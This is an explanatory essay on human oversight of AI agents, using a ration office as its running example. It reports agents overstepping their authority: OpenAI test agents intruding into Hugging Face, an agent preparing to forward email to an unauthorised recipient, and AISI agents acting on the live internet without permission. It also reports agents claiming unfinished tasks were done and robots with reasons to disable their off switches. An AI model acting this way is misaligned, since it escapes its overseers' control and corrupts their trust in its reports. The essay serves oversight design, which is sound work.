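An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. An official can overturn a recommendation before it affects anyone, but an agent may act before she knows what it plans to do. Suppose the ration office replaces its monthly list of recommendations with an agent that compares records, writes to families, reads their replies, orders home visits and cancels cards. If an official had to approve every step, the agent would spend most of its time waiting.

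An office can measure an agent's accuracy only on cases like those it has tested. An agent that handled those well may still pursue a goal other than the office's. For example, it may have learned to close cases quickly, which looked the same in the tests as deciding them correctly. If the agent were accurate enough, an official's review might not improve its decisions, but as long as nobody can verify a system's aims, the power to stop it limits the harm from being wrong about them.

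### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would instead have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

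Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is built to do whatever is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

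0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits for a human who always chooses correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, and the average rises to 6. A human who errs with probability *e* blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is better than acting as long as the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. Even if the human is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting raises the average from 2 to 3.5.

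If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting for human approval helps only when the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot with a 99% chance of being right should therefore wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. A less reliable human is worth waiting for if a bad action does far more harm than a good one does good. Suppose the robot has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. Acting without approval is then worth 4.9 on average, and waiting is better even if the human is wrong a third of the time.

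A robot that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting for approval, and to lose something whenever the human wrongly stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot has a reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But misplaced certainty is dangerous, because the robot would treat any human attempt to stop it as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

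Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss of value from extra uncertainty is also larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, which makes it a greater concern for agents that can do many different things.

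The argument assumes that the robot aims at the human's good and that her choice reflects, at least roughly, what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust her to be rational. The argument also assumes a single decision in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

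The ration office cannot verify that its agent has the right goal, but it can do the same calculation itself. If the office thinks a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing harm, it should want a veto, whatever the agent's estimate is. The office can't count on the agent to respect that veto, so the switch has to be out of the agent's reach.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. On 18 November, it disclosed that another agent had prepared to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised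 recipient but had not done so. OpenAI was not certain why this had happened.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, considers the July events a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

*A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 attempts at one task. A human reviewer stopped the most serious of these actions. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the figure does not show how often ordinary products would behave this way. The institute reported no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance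 and not on a technical barrier that would hold against a more capable agent.

The veto worked in the British test because someone examined the agent's proposals before they took effect. At OpenAI, even a perfect stop button would have been useless until someone noticed what the agents were doing, which didn't happen until six days after the intrusion had ended.

### Why people cannot approve every step

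Suppose a large company has 30,000 agents running at once. If each asks for approval every ten minutes, the company receives 180,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, one hour's requests take 1,500 hours to review, so 1,500 people would have to review requests without pause. To cover nights and weekends, the company would need 6,300 people working 40 hours a week, and each would decide 960 requests in an eight-hour shift.

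Thirty seconds is also too short to review many requests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A reviewer who saw only the finished result would have 30 seconds to judge work that would take a person at least two working days.

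Agents at AI companies already produce more work than people can easily check. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Review is also expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

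Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. If so, hiring more people to oversee them would not be enough. An agent's user has to do her own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. To judge properly, she would have to follow the agent's plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs, which appear faster than she can read them. After many requests for approval, she may grant them without paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

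A person who supervises an AI agent also gets less practice at doing the work herself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to take over. Much of the evidence that this happens with AI agents comes from people's own reports or from research on other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People may also adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise partway through a longer plan.

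Careless approval could also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will mainly teach agents to present their plans that way. In the off-switch game, the human's choice gives the agent information about what is good for her, but a reviewer who approves everything provides no such information.

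Some users of AI agents have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and interrupting when needed (being "on the loop"). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post relaying Anthropic's findings about its coding agent, Claude Code, reports that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often but also interrupt it more often. The longest sessions had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Supervising an agent this way may be a sensible use of users' attention if they can tell when to interrupt.

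### Approving only the most serious acts

The company with 30,000 agents could require approval for only one request in 100. That would leave 1,800 requests an hour to review, and 300 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. The company would need a fifth as many reviewers as before, and they would have 20 times as long for each decision.

Someone has to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. The column in The Business Times suggests considering an action's effect on the customer, the money at stake, whether the action can be reversed and how uncertain it is. By these criteria, a large transfer to a new recipient might need approval, but assembling documents might not. Reversibility can be misleading, though, because an action that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm. An office can restore a ration card in a minute, but a child may already have missed meals.

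The agent should not make this classification alone, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge how serious it is. The office could instead write fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every cancellation, and enforce them in software that the agent cannot change.

The reviewer also needs independent information. Neely warns that agents can build a convincing case for approval, and wants approvers to have more than the agent's own account of its proposed action. If the ration agent writes "father confirmed as lorry owner", the official should see the entry in the vehicle register and the father's reply. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also showing her alternative actions, rather than a single proposal to accept or reject, and letting her review related steps together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work.

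### Setting limits in advance

An organization can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. After the OpenAI incidents, several American banks tightened the limits on their own agents, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The banks restricted which systems the agents could use, what the agents could do in those systems, and how long they could keep working. They also blocked the agents' access to passwords and records.

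*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data a system may read, from action control, which determines what an agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. For example, a welfare office might let its agent read the vehicle register but forbid it to cancel a card based on a match that lacks a date of birth.

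*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person in charge of an agent write a "normative agenda". It contains the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to a human. After the agent has worked for a while, that person inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The theory builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea that a system should respond to human reasons, but applies it to people's longer-term plans and duties as well as to single actions.

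In their example, an agent handles email for the leader of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. She might well have approved each refusal, because the harm appears only in the pattern. Likewise, there could be a good reason for every home visit a ration agent skips, even if it never sends anyone to the most remote village. An official who approved each decision separately might not notice this, but could check for it after writing a rule such as "visit every village at least once a quarter".

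This arrangement also requires the agent to meet three conditions. Its instructions have to include reasons and exceptions, people have to be able to compare its conduct with those instructions, and revising the instructions has to change what it does. Baum and colleagues think agents do not yet meet these conditions in any substantial sense, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that organisations should wait before using a high-risk agent if anticipatory oversight is necessary for it and these conditions still cannot be met.

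An office could also write an agenda and file inspection reports only to satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues say their approach makes this pretence easier to recognise, but accept that it cannot prevent it.

Baum and colleagues hold that whoever writes the agenda must answer for the results even if she was not at fault. Suppose she set careful limits and inspected the agent's work, but it still wrongly cancelled a family's card. She would owe the family an explanation and perhaps an apology, because she was the one who could take precautions, but the family could not fairly blame her. This plausibly gives the family someone to question without making her a scapegoat. However, they restrict the theory to agents with one person in charge. A welfare agent might take instructions from a ministry, a district office and a vendor, and each could refer the family to the others.

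### Sampling, audit and the power to halt

If 2% of an agent's cancellations are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain four mistakes on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one. If only one cancellation in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes, and the office would need to check about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Sampling is therefore poor at detecting rare faults, which include the behaviour people fear most from agents, though it detects common ones well.

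An auditor also needs the raw record of the agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing this record with the agent's own summary, since an agent can leave out its failures. If the agent reports that it considered the father's letter, the record should show that it opened the letter before cancelling the card.

The power to halt an agent is harder to use than it sounds. An official who stops the ration agent because of a few wrong cancellations also stops it from issuing new cards, so she may hesitate. Once nobody in the office remembers how to do the work by hand, she may be unable to keep the agent off for more than a day. The banks' plans for operating without their agents are therefore an important part of being able to stop them.

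A halted agent can also leave cases unfinished, so the office should arrange for families to keep their grain if the agent stops halfway through a cancellation. Otherwise, an official who presses the button to protect families could harm them.

### What the AI Act and Article 21 would accept

Suppose a European welfare office and an Indian one use the same agent after the AI Act's oversight duties take effect. No Indian court seems to have ruled on such an agent, so the last column of the table is based on existing Indian rules about hearings and considering each case.

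| Form of authority | Article 14 of the AI Act | Fair procedure under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving only serious acts | Enough for those acts if the official can understand and refuse them; people must still oversee the rest | Enough if it covers every cancellation and the official hears the family first |
| Limits set in advance | Not enough without a way to monitor, override and stop the agent | Not enough, because nobody considers the family's own case |
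| Sampling and audit | Helps with monitoring, but cannot replace the power to intervene | Not enough for food, because the check comes after the loss and may miss the family |
| Power to halt | Required, but not enough by itself | Not enough, because it gives the family no hearing |

The European office can comply by combining these forms, without requiring an official to approve each cancellation. Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance fit Article 14 if they come with inspection, conditions for calling in a human and a way to stop the agent. This seems right, since Article 14 allows a system to act by default under oversight. But the overseer must be able to override the agent in any particular situation. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a day and she cannot find the family's case among them, she cannot in practice override its decision.

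It is less clear who must write the agenda, though it is probably the office, since it assigns the overseers. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing the agenda could change an agent so much that the office would become a provider under the AI Act, with heavier duties. A small office that feared this might avoid setting useful limits.

The Indian office has less freedom. An official should approve every cancellation, after considering the family's reply, until the state has shown that an agent can give the family a fair hearing. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 cancellations a month would take about two full-time officials. The agent could still renew cards and add newborns without approval, since these acts take nothing away from anyone.

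### When waiting costs lives

Waiting for approval is sometimes worse than making a mistake. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so if the driver needed a second and a half to approve emergency braking, the car would travel another 42 metres before it began to slow down. Baum and Laux point out that the driver can still exercise some authority in advance by adjusting the brake's sensitivity, perhaps within a range set by law.

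The off-switch game can also account for delay. If delay reduces the payoff by *c*, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10e − c, where *e* is the human's error rate. With a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 − c, so the robot should act at once if *c* is greater than 3. The same reasoning applies where no human is available, as in Matthias's example of diagnosing lung cancer in an area without a pathologist.

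The case for letting a machine act alone is strong when delay does serious harm, doing nothing is also unsafe, and the task is narrow enough to test thoroughly. An emergency brake meets all three conditions, but cancelling a ration card fails the first, because if the government waits another week, it loses only a little grain.

The office could require approval before the agent cuts off a family's food, but it should let the agent restore a card immediately and have an official check afterwards. If the agent discovers that it has confused the father with another man, the family goes without grain each day the agent waits for approval.

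An AI agent may be wrong that there is no time to wait for approval. In 1980, computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error was caught only because people compared the different warning systems. If a system had launched missiles automatically to save a few minutes, it might have started a nuclear war. Urgency therefore does not justify letting an agent act without approval when the action is irreversible and nobody can trust the warning.

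### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the false alarm of 1980 as an example. The paper divides AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program only displays the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools or decides which step to take next and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent also writes and runs new code.

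Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it can increase some benefits, since an agent that needs less guidance can save people more time. But mistakes can also build on one another over many steps, and an agent with access to more systems can do more damage. They think the last step in autonomy, when an agent writes and runs its own code, is especially dangerous for security. Developers can block harmful actions, such as sending data to outsiders, if they control which code an agent can run, but an agent that writes its own can cause breaches they did not foresee.

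Their conclusion is based on a review of products and earlier research, not a measured rate of harm, so it does not show how much risk each level adds. The incidents of 2026 make the concern more credible, but they mostly come from tests of unusually capable agents and are weak evidence about an ordinary office assistant.

Supporters of full autonomy hope that highly capable AI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, bring economic gains and make up for human error. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a machine with general human-level abilities. Most of these benefits seem to depend on a system's abilities, not on whether anyone can stop it. For example, a system that designs a better crop can wait while people test the crop. Supporters have a stronger argument where the benefit comes from speed, as with emergency braking.

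That argument conflicts less with Mitchell and colleagues' position than it seems to. A car that brakes without asking is not fully autonomous in their sense, because it cannot write new code for itself or choose a different task. Their definition is less clear for coding agents. Their scale puts any agent that creates and runs code at the top level, which would include many products programmers use every day. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a closed test environment.

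The narrower definition makes the prohibition more convincing. People can still inspect the work of an agent that writes code within limits it cannot change, and they can still switch it off. But if the agent can rewrite those limits, approvals, advance rules and the stop button work only as long as the agent cooperates. The ration office could let its agent write a program to compare two registers, but should not let it edit the program that blocks cancellations until an official approves them.
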